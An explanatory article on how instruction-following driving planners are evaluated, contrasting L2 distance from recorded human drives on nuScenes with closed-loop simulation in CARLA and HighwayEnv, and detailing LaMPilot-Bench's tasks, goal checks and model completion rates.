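# Evaluating instruction-following driving planners: distance from a recorded drive versus closed-loop simulation

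## Instruction-following planners and the two ways of testing them

A driving planner is the part of a driving system that decides the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds. An instruction-following planner does this in response to a command in ordinary language, such as "overtake the car ahead". Most planners instead receive target points or a few fixed codes for turning and keeping lane from navigation software, so a passenger cannot ask for anything else. *LaMPilot* (Ma, Cui and colleagues, 2023) gives overtaking as an example of a request that the driving systems of the time could not handle well.

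Researchers have built such planners in two ways. Ma and colleagues had a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, turn the command into a short program made of ready-made driving functions. For an overtaking command, the program waits until the next lane is clear, moves the car into it and holds a higher speed until the other car is behind. Other researchers use a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and text and outputs driving actions or a path. *LMDrive* (Shao, Hu and colleagues, 2023) presented an early one.

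### What a test has to establish

Suppose the ego vehicle (the one controlled by the planner under test) is behind a slow car, and the passenger says "overtake the car ahead". A test should first establish whether the planner did what the passenger asked. The command doesn't specify which side to pass on, how soon to start, or whether to return to the original lane, so the tester has to define a goal that includes every reasonable way of overtaking and nothing else.

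The test should also check that the manoeuvre was safe, because a car can overtake with only a few centimetres to spare. Sometimes the safe response is to disobey the command. Shao and colleagues include commands such as "change to left lane" on a single-lane road, where they expect the planner to refuse. A tester who counts only completed commands would mark that refusal as a failure.

Passing a test also doesn't show that the instruction caused the behaviour. A planner that overtakes every slow car will pass an overtaking test without using the instruction. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a junction where turning left and going straight are both safe, and a planner that always turns left succeeds whenever the command is "turn left". *LLM4AD* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested two rule-based drivers, which never receive the instruction, on the LaMPilot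 tasks. They completed 20.4% and 15.3% of the tasks, and neither had any collisions.

One remedy is to test the planner twice in the same scene with opposite commands, as You and colleagues do. Another is to remove other information about the route. Many planners receive target points as well as text, and can follow the points while ignoring the text. The test routes in *SafeDriveVLA* (2026) therefore leave out those signals, so the planner can learn where to go only from the text.

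### Open-loop evaluation: comparing a plan with a recording

In open-loop evaluation, the tester scores a planned path against a recording of a human driving. The plan cannot affect what the planner sees next, because the drive has already happened. The best-known source of these recordings is nuScenes, a public dataset of real drives with camera, lidar (laser range-finder) and radar data, maps and annotations.

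Take a recording in which the human driver did overtake. The test runs like this:

1. The tester picks a moment just before the manoeuvre and gives the planner the camera images from that moment, the car's speed and the command.
2. The planner outputs the positions where it would put the car after one, two and three seconds.
3. The tester looks up the logged trajectory, which is the path, with timings, that the human driver took, and measures the straight-line distance between planned and logged positions at the same moments. This distance is the L2 error. If the three distances are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1 m, the average is 0.6 m.
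4. The tester moves on to another moment in the recording. The new images come from where the human was, wherever the last plan would have put the car.

Shao and colleagues object to comparing the planner's actions with an expert's without carrying them out. They argue that a test of "turn right" has to include the changes that turning right causes.

A second difficulty, which matters more for instructions, is that a recording holds only one driver's choice. If the human stayed behind the slow car, the recording contains no overtaking, and a planner that correctly pulls out into the next lane gets an error of about 3.5 m, the width of a lane. Even if the human did overtake, a planner that starts the same manoeuvre two seconds later will look wrong for most of it. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the general point in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that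 a logged trajectory is one driver's response to one history of interactions and not a universal optimum.

### Closed-loop evaluation: letting the planner drive

In closed-loop evaluation, the tester executes the planner's output step by step, so that each action changes the next situation the planner faces. This requires a simulator or a real car on a road. Work on driving by language repeatedly uses two simulators, HighwayEnv and CARLA. HighwayEnv simulates tactical decisions such as changing lanes, and simple driving models move the other cars. Ma and colleagues built LaMPilot-Bench on it, and their language models receive a written description of positions and speeds instead of camera images. CARLA is far more detailed, with towns, weather and traffic lights. It renders camera images and lidar scans from whatever position the ego vehicle reaches. Shao and colleagues' LangAuto benchmark,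 released with LMDrive, runs in CARLA.

A LangAuto run goes round the following loop:

1. CARLA renders the view from four cameras and a lidar scan at the car's present position.
2. The model takes these, together with earlier frames and the current instruction, and predicts a short series of waypoints (positions to drive through) and a flag for whether it has finished the instruction.
3. Two controllers, one for heading and one for speed, convert the waypoints into steering, throttle and braking.
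4. The simulator moves the ego vehicle and everyone else on the road forward by a fraction of a second, and the loop starts again with fresh images.

The run ends when the car finishes the route or fails. If it strays too far from the route, the benchmark treats that as a violation of the instruction and stops the run.

Closed-loop simulation is a much harder test of the overtaking command. The car ahead might speed up halfway through, or another car might come up from behind in the target lane. The planner also has to keep track of its own half-finished manoeuvre, a situation that an open-loop test includes only if the human driver was in the same position at the same time.

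### Non-reactive simulation

Non-reactive simulation lies between the two. The ego vehicle moves as the planner decides, while other road users replay their recorded paths whatever it does. NAVSIM, a benchmark built on real recordings, simulates a single four-second plan this way and scores it for safety and progress. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, class NAVSIM as open-loop because the planner never sees the result of its plan, while Guan and colleagues put it in a separate category. *DriveE2E* (2025) is closer to closed-loop simulation. Its other vehicles also replay recorded paths, but the simulator gives the planner new images generated from the ego vehicle's actual position.

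| Test | Other road users | What the planner sees next |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, open-loop | Replay the recording | The recording, from the human's position |
| NAVSIM | Replay the recording | Nothing further: one plan of four seconds |
| DriveE2E | Replay recorded paths | Generated images from its own position |
| CARLA routes | Respond to the ego vehicle | Generated images from its own position |

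Replayed traffic can make both aggressive and overly cautious planners look better than they are in an overtaking test. If the ego vehicle cuts in sharply, the car behind it stays on its recorded path, so the manoeuvre may look safe. Wang and colleagues note that in a reactive simulator, that car might brake or swerve and create a new danger. A planner that keeps away from all other traffic gets high safety scores over four seconds, but in live traffic it may never find a gap it will accept.

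### Compounding error

The main technical reason to use closed-loop simulation is that small mistakes can add up. For example, a planner driving a car at 10 m/s along a straight road might always steer very slightly to the left, so that the car follows a curve with a radius of 2,250 m. After a distance *d* on a curve of radius *R*, the sideways drift is roughly *d*²/(2*R*). A three-second plan covers 30 m, so the drift at the end of it is 900/4,500 = 0.2 m. In an open-loop test, the L2 errors at one, two and three seconds are about 0.02, 0.09 and 0.20 m, an average of 0.10 m. This is a very good score, and it stays the same however long the recording is, because each new plan starts from the human driver's position in the middle of the lane.

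In thirty seconds, the planner drives ten such plans end to end. If it straightens the car at the start of every plan but does not steer back to the middle of the lane, the car drifts 10 × 0.2 = 2 m. A car 1.8 m wide in a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so it crosses the line during the fifth plan. If the planner never straightens the car, the drift after 300 m is 90,000/4,500 = 20 m, and the car leaves the road well before then.

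Real planners are worse than this in one respect, because most of them learn by imitating human drivers, who rarely drift towards the edge of a lane. Once the car is there, the planner receives images unlike those it learned from, and its next decision is likely to be worse than the last. *LaWanle* (2026) describes this as the standard failing of planners cloned from human driving. But real planners are also better in that new images give them a chance to correct themselves. A planner that makes larger errors but steers back to the middle each time can stay in its lane indefinitely, and would still have a higher L2 error than the drifting planner.

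The same thing can happen with speed. Wang and colleagues describe a planner that drives slightly too slowly. Over four seconds in NAVSIM, this lowers its progress score by about 2%. Over a long route in CARLA, it misses a green light, waits through the red, is penalized for slowness and runs out of time. They call this the snowball effect and suggest it as a possible explanation for disagreements between the two kinds of test, but they have not measured it directly.

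### The basic measures

Time-to-collision (TTC) is the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their present velocity. When one car follows another in the same lane, TTC is the gap divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A gap of 20 m closing at 10 m/s gives a TTC of 2 s. TTC changes during a run, so Ma and colleagues keep the smallest value. TTC does not reflect the danger when a car follows 3 m behind another at exactly the same speed. The gap is not closing, so there is no finite TTC, but any sudden braking by the car in front would cause a crash.

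The collision rate is usually the share of test cases that contain a collision. Some benchmarks instead count collisions per kilometre, as Shao and colleagues do, and the two figures are not comparable. In an open-loop test, a collision means only that the planned path overlaps a place where another road user was in the recording.

The completion rate is the share of test cases in which the planner reaches the goal set for the instruction. Ma and colleagues count a lane change as complete only if the car is in the target lane and pointing along it, within the time limit and without a collision. CARLA's route completion is a different measure, the percentage of a route's length that the car has covered, so a car can score high on it without finishing any route.

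A composite score combines several such measures into one number. In a made-up example, the score is the completion rate minus twice the collision rate. A planner that completes 90% of its commands and crashes in the other 10% scores 90 − 20 = 70, the same as one that completes 70% and never crashes. The score alone doesn't show this difference in safety, which would matter to passengers.

### What each method costs

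Open-loop tests are quick to run because each moment in a recording can be tested separately, so a tester can spread thousands of them over many machines at once. A closed-loop run has to proceed in order because each step depends on the one before, and Wang and colleagues report that a CARLA evaluation takes hours per model. Using a vision-language model slows the run further. In *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2026) report that such a model takes 0.5 to 2 seconds to produce one answer on typical onboard hardware, while the control loop must finish in 20 to 100 milliseconds. If the planner makes a new decision every 100 milliseconds, thirty seconds of driving takes 300 answers, or between two and a half and ten minutes of computing. A simulator can stop its clock while the planner works, which makes the test possible but hides a delay that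 would matter a great deal on a road.

Testing against a recording is also more repeatable, since the same planner on the same data gives practically the same L2 error every time. Wang and colleagues report that in CARLA the same model's score varies by about 5 points out of 100 when only the random seed changes, and most published scores come from a single run. Shao and colleagues ran each of their models three times. Their best model averaged 36.2 on the long routes, with a spread of 2.3 points, while another model averaged 42.8 on shorter routes, with a spread of 7.2 points. A three-point lead in one run is therefore weak evidence that one planner is better than another.

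Differences in realism complicate the comparison between the two tests. A recording has real images and real traffic, while CARLA simulates both. Its images come from a game engine, and *LaWanle* warns that its few scripted scenes let a planner overfit to the simulator. According to *nuPlan-R* (2025), a widely used rule-based traffic model often fails to cooperate at junctions and produces dangerous encounters that human drivers would avoid. In *RECAST* (2026), the same planner got different closed-loop results depending on the method used to render the vehicles around it, so a crash in simulation may result from the rendering rather than the planner.

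A recording is realistic only while the planner does what the human driver did. If the planner pulls out to overtake where the human did not, the recorded images show the view from the wrong position, and the recorded traffic is still responding to the human's car. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of motorway roadworks, adds that replay fixes the car's progress along the route in advance, so it cannot reveal whether a planner stays safe by hardly moving. Guan and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims a better planner report results from at least one test on real recordings and one in reactive simulation.

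## L2 error on nuScenes: what a small distance from the human path shows

nuScenes contains about 1,000 short recordings of city driving, most of them from Boston and Singapore. In their survey, Guo and Su found more driving VLAs with published results on nuScenes than on any other benchmark. The recordings have annotations every half second, so a three-second plan is usually a list of six positions. If the planner puts the car at (*x*, *y*) at time *t*, and the human driver was at (*x̂*, *ŷ*), the error is

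L2(*t*) = √[(*x* − *x̂*)² + (*y* − *ŷ*)²]

Testers average the L2 error over all the test moments and report it at 1, 2 and 3 seconds, usually with the mean of those three figures. The error does not depend on direction, so a plan that ends 1 m too far along the lane gets the same error as one that ends 1 m to the side, although the second may put the car in the path of oncoming traffic.

### Two conventions under one name

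Researchers do not agree on what "L2 at 2 seconds" means. The code released with UniAD, a planner from 2023, takes the error at exactly that moment. The code for two other planners, ST-P3 and VAD, takes the mean of the errors at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) names the two conventions NoAvg and TemAvg, and *ActiveAD* (2024) gives a formula for each. Errors usually grow with time, so the second convention mixes in the small early ones and produces a lower figure. Yang (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look*, lists UniAD under both:

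| Convention | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error at that moment (UniAD) | 0.48 m | 0.96 m | 1.65 m | 1.03 m |
| Mean up to that moment (ST-P3, VAD) | 0.44 m | 0.67 m | 0.96 m | 0.69 m |

The choice of convention alone can lower the average by a third or more. For the model in *ExploreVLA* (2026), the two conventions give averages of 0.77 m and 0.44 m. Anyone comparing one planner's 0.7 m with another's 1.0 m therefore has to check the code first to see which convention each used.

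Testers also differ in which moments they include. Each recording lasts about 20 seconds, and plans made in the last three seconds have no complete logged trajectory to compare with. Some testers drop those moments, which leaves 5,119 of the 6,019 in the validation set, and others score whatever part of the path exists. ST-P3's code mistakenly filled the gap with positions from other recordings. *DriveLM* (2023) uses only moments when the driver's intention changes. These are harder, so errors on them are not comparable with errors on the full set.

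### The collision rate printed beside it

Most papers report an open-loop collision rate alongside L2 error. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) uses the usual method, which checks whether a box for the ego vehicle at each planned position overlaps boxes for the recorded vehicles and pedestrians. UniAD's calculation leaves out pedestrians, so the same path can have two different collision rates, as *ActiveAD* points out.

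Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found further faults in the usual collision-checking code. It keeps the car's box pointing in its original direction even when the car turns, so it misses some collisions and reports others that would not happen. It also averages over time steps, so a plan that hits another car only at its sixth position counts as a sixth of a collision. Li and colleagues estimate the car's heading from the path, use a finer grid, and count a plan as colliding if the box overlaps an obstacle at any step. They report an average collision rate of 0.33% for VAD, while Yang lists 0.14% for a version with identical L2 errors.

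### A planner that receives no images

The same study is best known for a result about ego status, meaning the car's own speed, acceleration and heading. Li and colleagues trained a small neural network, Ego-MLP, on only the ego status and a driving command such as "turn left", without camera images or information about other road users. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* had already presented a similar network that also received the car's past positions. Li and colleagues removed these because a human driver had produced them, so they might reveal part of the path the network had to predict.

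They also tested an even simpler rule, continuing straight ahead at the current speed. The table shows some of their results. The last column gives the rate at which planned paths run into a kerb or other road boundary, a measure they introduced.

| Planner | Average L2 | Collisions | Kerb collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at present speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
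| VAD, with ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| The same VAD, blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| UniAD | 0.66 m | 0.62% | 1.72% |
| UniAD, with a collision-avoidance step | 0.77 m | 0.51% | 7.83% |
| BEV-Planner | 0.55 m | 0.59% | 4.26% |
| BEV-Planner, also trained on maps | 0.96 m | 0.89% | 2.60% |

(VAD's L2 figures here match those that Yang lists under the averaged convention, so the whole column probably follows it.)

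Ego-MLP has a slightly lower L2 error than VAD, which processes images from all around the car. Li and colleagues varied VAD's inputs to see which ones its plans depended on. With blank images, VAD could no longer detect anything, yet its L2 error rose by only 9 cm. Changing the speed input had a far larger effect. With the speed set to zero, the model planned to stay almost still, and its average error was 6.16 m. Halving the speed gave an error of 3.19 m, about half as much, as one would expect if the model mostly multiplies speed by time. An input of 100 m/s gave an average error of 208 m.

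The cameras are still useful. A version of VAD without ego status had an error of 1.25 m with images and 4.33 m without them. But a model that is given the speed can do well on this test without learning much from the images.

A low average L2 error on nuScenes shows mainly that a planner can continue what the car is already doing. This is partly because of the data. Li and colleagues classify 73.9% of nuScenes as driving straight ahead, and for most of that time a car that keeps its current speed and direction will end up close to where the human did. This is a serious problem for evaluating instruction following, because passengers usually speak up to change what the car is doing.

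### Three measures, three rankings

The table also shows how much the assessment of a planner depends on the measure. UniAD's L2 error is almost twice that of Ego-MLP, but its plans hit the kerb less often. UniAD also has an optional last step that moves the path away from other vehicles. This step lowers the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51%, but it more than quadruples the rate at which plans hit the kerb because it ignores where the road ends. If only the collision rate were reported, the step would appear to improve safety.

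BEV-Planner, a simple planner that Li and colleagues built for comparison, shows the opposite pattern. When they also trained it to recognize map features, its L2 error and collisions increased, but its kerb collisions fell by more than a third. When they separated the results by driving command, they found that map training cut the collision rate on turns from 2.25% to 0.78% but raised it on straight roads from 0.40% to 0.91%. Only 13% of the test scenes are turns, so the improvement there doesn't show in the overall average.

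The kerb measure also has a weakness, because a car that hardly moves rarely reaches a kerb. VAD with its speed input set to zero had a kerb collision rate of 1.23%, lower than that of any planner in the table.

### "Change to the left lane"

None of these measures involves an instruction, so this example adds one to a typical nuScenes moment. The human driver keeps to the lane at a steady 10 m/s. The passenger says "change to the left lane", which is free and has its centre 3.5 m away. One planner obeys, holding the same speed and changing lane smoothly over four seconds, so its sideways distance from the human's path after *t* seconds is 1.75 × (1 − cos(π*t*/4)) metres. Another planner ignores the command, stays in the lane and drives slightly too slowly, at 9.7 m/s. The table gives their L2 errors and those of two planners that do something worse.

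| Plan | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Average | Average, ST-P3 convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the left lane | 0.51 m | 1.75 m | 2.99 m | 1.75 m | 0.89 m |
| Ignores the command | 0.30 m | 0.60 m | 0.90 m | 0.60 m | 0.38 m |
| Changes to the right lane | 0.51 m | 1.75 m | 2.99 m | 1.75 m | 0.89 m |
| Moves halfway and straddles the line | 0.26 m | 0.88 m | 1.49 m | 0.88 m | 0.45 m |

The planner that ignores the passenger has about a third of the error of the one that obeys, and a planner that copied the human exactly would have no error. The planner that moves into the wrong lane gets the same score as the obedient one, because L2 error measures only the distance from the human path, not the direction. The planner that ends up astride the lane marking is probably the most dangerous of the four, yet it has a lower error than the one that completes the manoeuvre.

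Training a planner to minimize L2 error would teach it to disregard the passenger whenever the passenger wanted something the human driver had not done.

### "Drive more gently"

Some instructions have no single right path. Suppose the human driver accelerated from 10 m/s at 2 m/s², and the command is "drive more gently". Any lower acceleration would comply. After *t* seconds, a plan with acceleration *a* would put the car ½ × |2 − *a*| × *t*² metres from the human's position.

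| Planned acceleration | Gentler than the human? | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m/s² | No | 0.25 m | 1.00 m | 2.25 m | 1.17 m |
| 1 m/s² | Yes | 0.50 m | 2.00 m | 4.50 m | 2.33 m |
| 0.5 m/s² | Yes | 0.75 m | 3.00 m | 6.75 m | 3.50 m |
| 0 (keeps its speed) | Yes | 1.00 m | 4.00 m | 9.00 m | 4.67 m |

The only plan that disobeys the instruction has the lowest error. The errors of the three gentle plans differ by a factor of two, though a passenger might be happy with any of them.

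L2 error also misses much of what makes a ride gentle. A car could repeat a half-second cycle in which it coasts for an eighth of a second, accelerates at 4 m/s² for a quarter of a second, and coasts for another eighth. It would gain speed at the same average rate as the human's car and pass through the same six positions at the same times, so its L2 error would be zero even though its passengers would feel two jolts a second.

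### When the human really was following the instruction

The lane-change result reverses if the human driver changed lanes because someone asked for it. A planner that makes the same manoeuvre then has an error of zero, and one that stays in the lane at the right speed has an error of 1.75 m. For this kind of recording, L2 error partly reflects whether the planner followed the instruction.

However, starting late still raises the error a lot. A planner that makes the same lane change as the human, but one second later, has an average error of 1.00 m. If it starts two seconds later, the error is 1.58 m, hardly lower than if it never changed lanes.

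A low L2 error does not show that the instruction had any effect, so the tester has to rerun the planner with the instruction removed or replaced.

### Recordings with instructions attached

*doScenes* (Roy, Perisetla and colleagues, 2024) adds free-form instructions to the nuScenes recordings. The original drivers had not been given any, so annotators watched each clip afterwards and applied a "taxi test", writing what a passenger would have had to tell a taxi driver to get the same behaviour. They left the instruction blank if the driver needed no telling, for example when waiting at a red light. Roy and colleagues describe the result as a proxy for real instructions and caution that it covers where the car should go but not necessarily how fast or in what style, so it offers little help with "drive more gently". They also consider instructions that refer to moving objects, such as "follow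 the white van", impossible to evaluate open-loop, since the right path depends on what the van does next.

*Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer, 2026) uses these instructions to test OpenEMMA, an open-source planner built on a vision-language model. It compares OpenEMMA's plans for 849 scenes with and without the passenger's words in the prompt, using average displacement error (ADE), which is L2 error averaged over the planned positions. The mean error was 98.7% lower with instructions, but this drop came from a few absurd plans. Without instructions, OpenEMMA sometimes placed positions far outside the scene, often when the car should have been standing still, and the mean error was over 6,000 m. With the worst 2.5% of cases removed, the error was slightly higher with instructions (2.929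 m) than without them (2.879 m).

The paper reports that using the instruction with the lowest error in each scene improves the result by 5.1%, to 2.732 m, but this is weak evidence that phrasing matters. Many scenes have several instructions, and OpenEMMA's output varies somewhat from run to run, so the best of several attempts would usually beat a single attempt even if the instructions had no effect. A fairer baseline would be the best of an equal number of runs without instructions. Instruction length made little difference, except that instructions of up to four words raised the error from 3.00 m to 3.32 m.

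OpenEMMA is also a poor planner by this measure. Yang lists its average L2 error on nuScenes as 2.81 m, more than three times the error from driving straight at constant speed. Better planners might gain more from instructions, and a later study tested this with stronger models and better controls.

For *doPlan*, Roy, Tandon and colleagues (2026) collected 5,154 instructions for longer stretches of driving, from 30 seconds to more than eight minutes, in nuPlan, a larger set of real recordings. They gave four models the same sensor data with no instruction, the correct one, an unrelated one from another drive, or one altered to ask for different behaviour, for example by swapping left and right. The table gives the ADE over five seconds, averaged over 4,315 instructions.

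| Model | None | Correct | Unrelated | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEMMA | 3.34 m | 3.31 m | 3.36 m | 3.34 m |
| AutoVLA | 2.66 m | 2.78 m | 2.85 m | 2.87 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.98 m | 2.10 m | 2.11 m | 2.08 m |
| Alpamayo 2.0 | 1.45 m | 1.83 m | 1.82 m | 1.86 m |

Three of the four models came closer to the human path with no instruction than with the correct one. For Alpamayo 2.0, the most accurate of them, the correct instruction raised the error by 26%, about as much as an unrelated one. Only AutoVLA's error differed noticeably between the correct and the altered instruction, by 9 cm.

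The timing of the manoeuvres could explain this result even if the models do use language. Roy and colleagues could match 2,161 instructions to a manoeuvre in the recording. Half of those manoeuvres began more than 24.6 seconds after the moment of the test, and only 9.8% fell within the five seconds that the models plan. If the passenger asks for a left turn that is half a minute away, a good planner should usually carry on as before, so its L2 error should hardly change.

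A separate analysis therefore covered only turns that began within the five seconds. Alpamayo 2.0's path ended at least a metre towards the requested side in 49.3% of these cases with the correct instruction and 48.0% without it. This points to a real failure to use the instruction, but only 4.4% of the 612 matched turns qualified, or about 27, which is too few to be conclusive. Measuring how far the plan moves when the instruction is reversed tests instruction-following more directly than L2 does, and *Language2Drive* develops this test much further.

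### What L2 is still good for

Like other open-loop tests on recordings, L2 evaluation takes few resources to run, is repeatable and uses real sensor data. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, says such tests are useful for measuring how well a model fits recorded driving, but treats the scores as auxiliary indicators rather than final evidence of driving quality.

L2 is also good at catching gross errors. It exposed OpenEMMA's plans that left the scene, and it would expose a planner that had mixed up its units or misread its speed. An error of several metres on an ordinary straight road nearly always means that something is broken. But a small difference, such as 0.35 m against 0.37 m, is weak evidence of which planner drives better.

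According to Guo and Su, NAVSIM replaced nuScenes as the standard open-loop test from 2025 onward. New papers still report nuScenes L2, but often add other results to make up for its weaknesses. *PrismAD* (2026) adds separate results on a subset of turns and a closed-loop crash test. It uses VAD's protocol for L2 and SparseDrive's for collisions, so readers have to check both protocols before comparing its results with another paper's.

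Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DriveWLA*, report both L2 error and collision rate for a model that they did not fine-tune on nuScenes. The model's average L2 error is 0.94 m, against 0.67 m for OpenDriveVLA, which had been fine-tuned on that data. Its collision rate is 0.09%, against 0.30% for OpenDriveVLA. Ranking the two by L2 alone would put OpenDriveVLA first, even though its planned paths overlap other road users about three times as often.

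In *BEVLM*, Monninger, Xie and colleagues (2026) reduced UniAD's L2 error from 1.05 m to 1.00 m in one version and 0.97 m in another. They warned that open-loop results give limited information about real driving, partly because the cars in nuScenes mostly go straight. They also ran a closed-loop test of dangerous situations, in which the 1.00 m version had fewer collisions than the 0.97 m version.

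## LaMPilot-Bench: commands turned into programs and goal conditions in HighwayEnv

An L2 score depends on what one human driver did. LaMPilot-Bench replaces the recorded drive with a goal, and any drive that reaches the goal without a collision counts as a success. Researchers from Purdue University, Toyota's InfoTech Labs and two other universities posted it in December 2023 and presented it at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2024. LaMPilot-Bench and LangAuto are the two early closed-loop tests of driving from language instructions.

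### Six kinds of task

The benchmark has 4,900 scenes, 500 of them set aside for testing. Each scene has an instruction of 2 to 14 words, a starting state for the simulator, and goal conditions that a computer can check. The planner receives the instruction but not the conditions. Ma and colleagues published a checking procedure for each kind of task:

| Task | Scenes | Goal condition |
|---|---|---|
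| Routing at a junction | 1,500 | Reaches the destination by the requested route |
| Following distance | 1,200 | Keeps the requested gap, within a tolerance, for a set time |
| Speed | 1,200 | Keeps the requested speed, within a tolerance, for a set time |
| Lane change | 400 | Is in the target lane and pointing along it |
| Overtaking | 400 | Is ahead of the other car by more than a set distance |
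| Pulling over | 200 | Has parked at the target position |

The car must also meet its goal within 60 seconds, and any collision is an immediate failure.

In almost half the scenes, the command is only to change speed or following distance, which a driver could do with cruise control. Lane changes and overtaking make up 16%. If the test scenes have the same mix, a planner that fails every lane change and overtaking task can still complete 84% of its tasks. The results table gives a single completion rate for all six kinds of task.

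Some checks are also looser than their commands. One instruction is to go around the car in front "using the right lane", but the overtaking check only measures how far ahead the ego vehicle gets, so a planner that passes on the left would also satisfy it.

### From "make a right lane change" to a program

The test of a lane-change command runs like this:

1. The benchmark's software turns the simulator's numbers into sentences. They might tell the model that the car is doing 31.3 m/s in the fourth of five lanes from the right, with another car 25.7 m ahead doing 22.1 m/s.
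2. The language model receives these sentences, the instruction "make a right lane change", and documentation for the driving functions it may use.
3. The model writes out its reasoning and then a short Python program.
4. The software runs the program in HighwayEnv.
5. At every time step, the evaluator looks for a collision, then checks whether the car meets the goal condition for a lane change, with some tolerance for its heading.

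A program for this command, using the benchmark's functions, could look like this:

```python
def change_to_right_lane():
    ego = get_ego_vehicle()
    right = get_right_lane(ego)
    if right is None:
        say("There is no lane to the right.")
        return
    while not is_safe_enter(right):
        yield autopilot()
    set_target_lane(right)
```

The program first checks for a lane on the right and tells the passenger if there isn't one. It then waits for a safe gap. Each `yield autopilot()` lets a conventional controller drive the car for one step, after which the program checks the gap again. The last line changes the target lane, and the controller steers.

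The model writes the program once, at the start, so it doesn't have to produce new text while the car is moving. Ma and colleagues chose this design because language models are too slow for split-second tasks such as avoiding a collision.

### The driving functions and their safety rules

The functions fall into four groups. One reports the ego vehicle's settings and can pass a message to the passenger. Another finds lanes, stop signs and other vehicles, with their speeds and distances. Planning functions choose a turn at the next junction or check whether a lane is safe to enter. Control functions set the car's target speed, its target lane or the time gap to the vehicle in front.

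Several of these have safety rules built in. `is_safe_enter` returns "true" only if neither the ego vehicle nor the car behind it in the new lane would have to brake harder than 5 m/s². `autopilot` slows for the vehicle in front and stops at red lights and stop signs. Its default time gap is 1.5 seconds, or 45 m at 30 m/s. If the generated program raises an error, the car switches to autopilot.

These rules don't cover everything, because the model selects which functions to call. The shortest program Ma and colleagues give for "make a right lane change" sets the target lane to the one on the right without calling `is_safe_enter`, and the documentation of `set_target_lane` doesn't mention a safety check.

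Their main example, an overtaking program, does check the gap. It then sets a target speed of 46.7 m/s (168 km/h), which is 1.5 times the other car's speed of 31.1 m/s. This exceeds HighwayEnv's maximum of 40 m/s, which is set in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.kinematics*. None of the six goal checks includes a speed limit, so a planner can exceed a speed limit and still complete its task.

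A program can also fail because it checks the wrong thing at the start. Cui and colleagues describe a car stopped 6.8 m behind another stationary car. The passenger says "Alright, you can start driving", and the model writes a program that stops only if the car ahead is less than 5 m away. The check passes, so the car may set off and hit the one in front. Cui and colleagues blame most failures on the model planning this way, from one description of the scene, without allowing for what may happen next.

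### Only instructions with one clear outcome

Software varied the starting positions, traffic and task in each scene, and annotators then wrote an instruction to match each goal. According to Cui and colleagues, senior reviewers checked the wording and rejected any instruction that was ambiguous or did not correspond to exactly one goal. Annotators had to replace each rejected instruction with a new one.

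This makes the scoring reliable, since a planner can't fail just because the tester interpreted the command differently. But it also excludes much of what passengers say, such as "Drive more gently" or "I'm late", which have no single goal state or right path. The benchmark doesn't test whether a planner can work out what a vague request means or ask about it.

LaMPilot-Bench doesn't reward refusals either. Ma and colleagues expect the language model to spot unsafe instructions and suggest alternatives, but all six checks require the planner to reach the goal.

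One way to test commands about how to drive is to compare the drive with one in the same scene without a command. *Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) does this in HighwayEnv, though not on LaMPilot-Bench. A request to go faster or slower counts as followed if it changes the car's mean speed by at least 2 m/s. The planner chooses one of five actions, such as changing lane or slowing down, every half second. It did what the passenger wanted in 93% of trials with 24 commands.

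However, mean speed is only a rough measure of driving manner. When the passenger asked for gentle driving because of carsickness, the planner's mean speed on a motorway merge was 12.0 m/s, compared with 19.2 m/s without a command. Mean speed, like L2 error, doesn't show whether the slower ride was jerky.

### Completion rates

Ma and colleagues tested five language models in October and November 2023, each in three ways: with no example programs, with three examples written by a programmer, and with a library of programs built with human feedback. To build the library, a person watched the model drive in 100 scenes from outside the test set and commented on the results. The model, which was not retrained, revised its programs, and the software stored those the person approved so the model could reuse them for similar commands.

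| Model | No examples | Three examples | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 20.4% | 63.3% | 32.7% |
| PaLM 2 | 35.7% | 71.4% | 45.5% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 40.8% | 83.7% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4 | 72.4% | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74.5% | 80.6% | 87.3% |

A licensed driver, steering with the arrow keys and watching the simulation on a screen, completed 98.0% of the tasks. Ma and colleagues suggest that some tasks, such as turning left across heavy traffic, are hard even for a person to finish in time.

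Two rule-based drivers that never receive the instruction mark the lower end of the scale. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which adjusts its speed to the car in front, scores 20.4%. MOBIL, which also changes lanes whenever another lane looks better, scores 15.3%. Some commands probably match what these drivers do anyway, such as going straight on at a junction. MOBIL may do worse because its unrequested lane changes make it fail some of those tasks.

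Llama 2 without examples has the same completion rate and LaMPilot driving score as IDM. The most likely explanation is that most of its programs failed and left the car on autopilot, which also follows IDM. A model can therefore score about 20% on this benchmark without writing a working program. GPT-4's 72.4% is far higher, so the instructions must have affected how it drove.

Three examples helped every model and tripled Llama 2's rate, so much of the difficulty was evidently in learning to use the functions rather than in understanding English. Human feedback gave GPT-4 its best result, but Llama 2 and PaLM 2 did much worse with feedback than with three examples, perhaps because they produced few programs worth saving.

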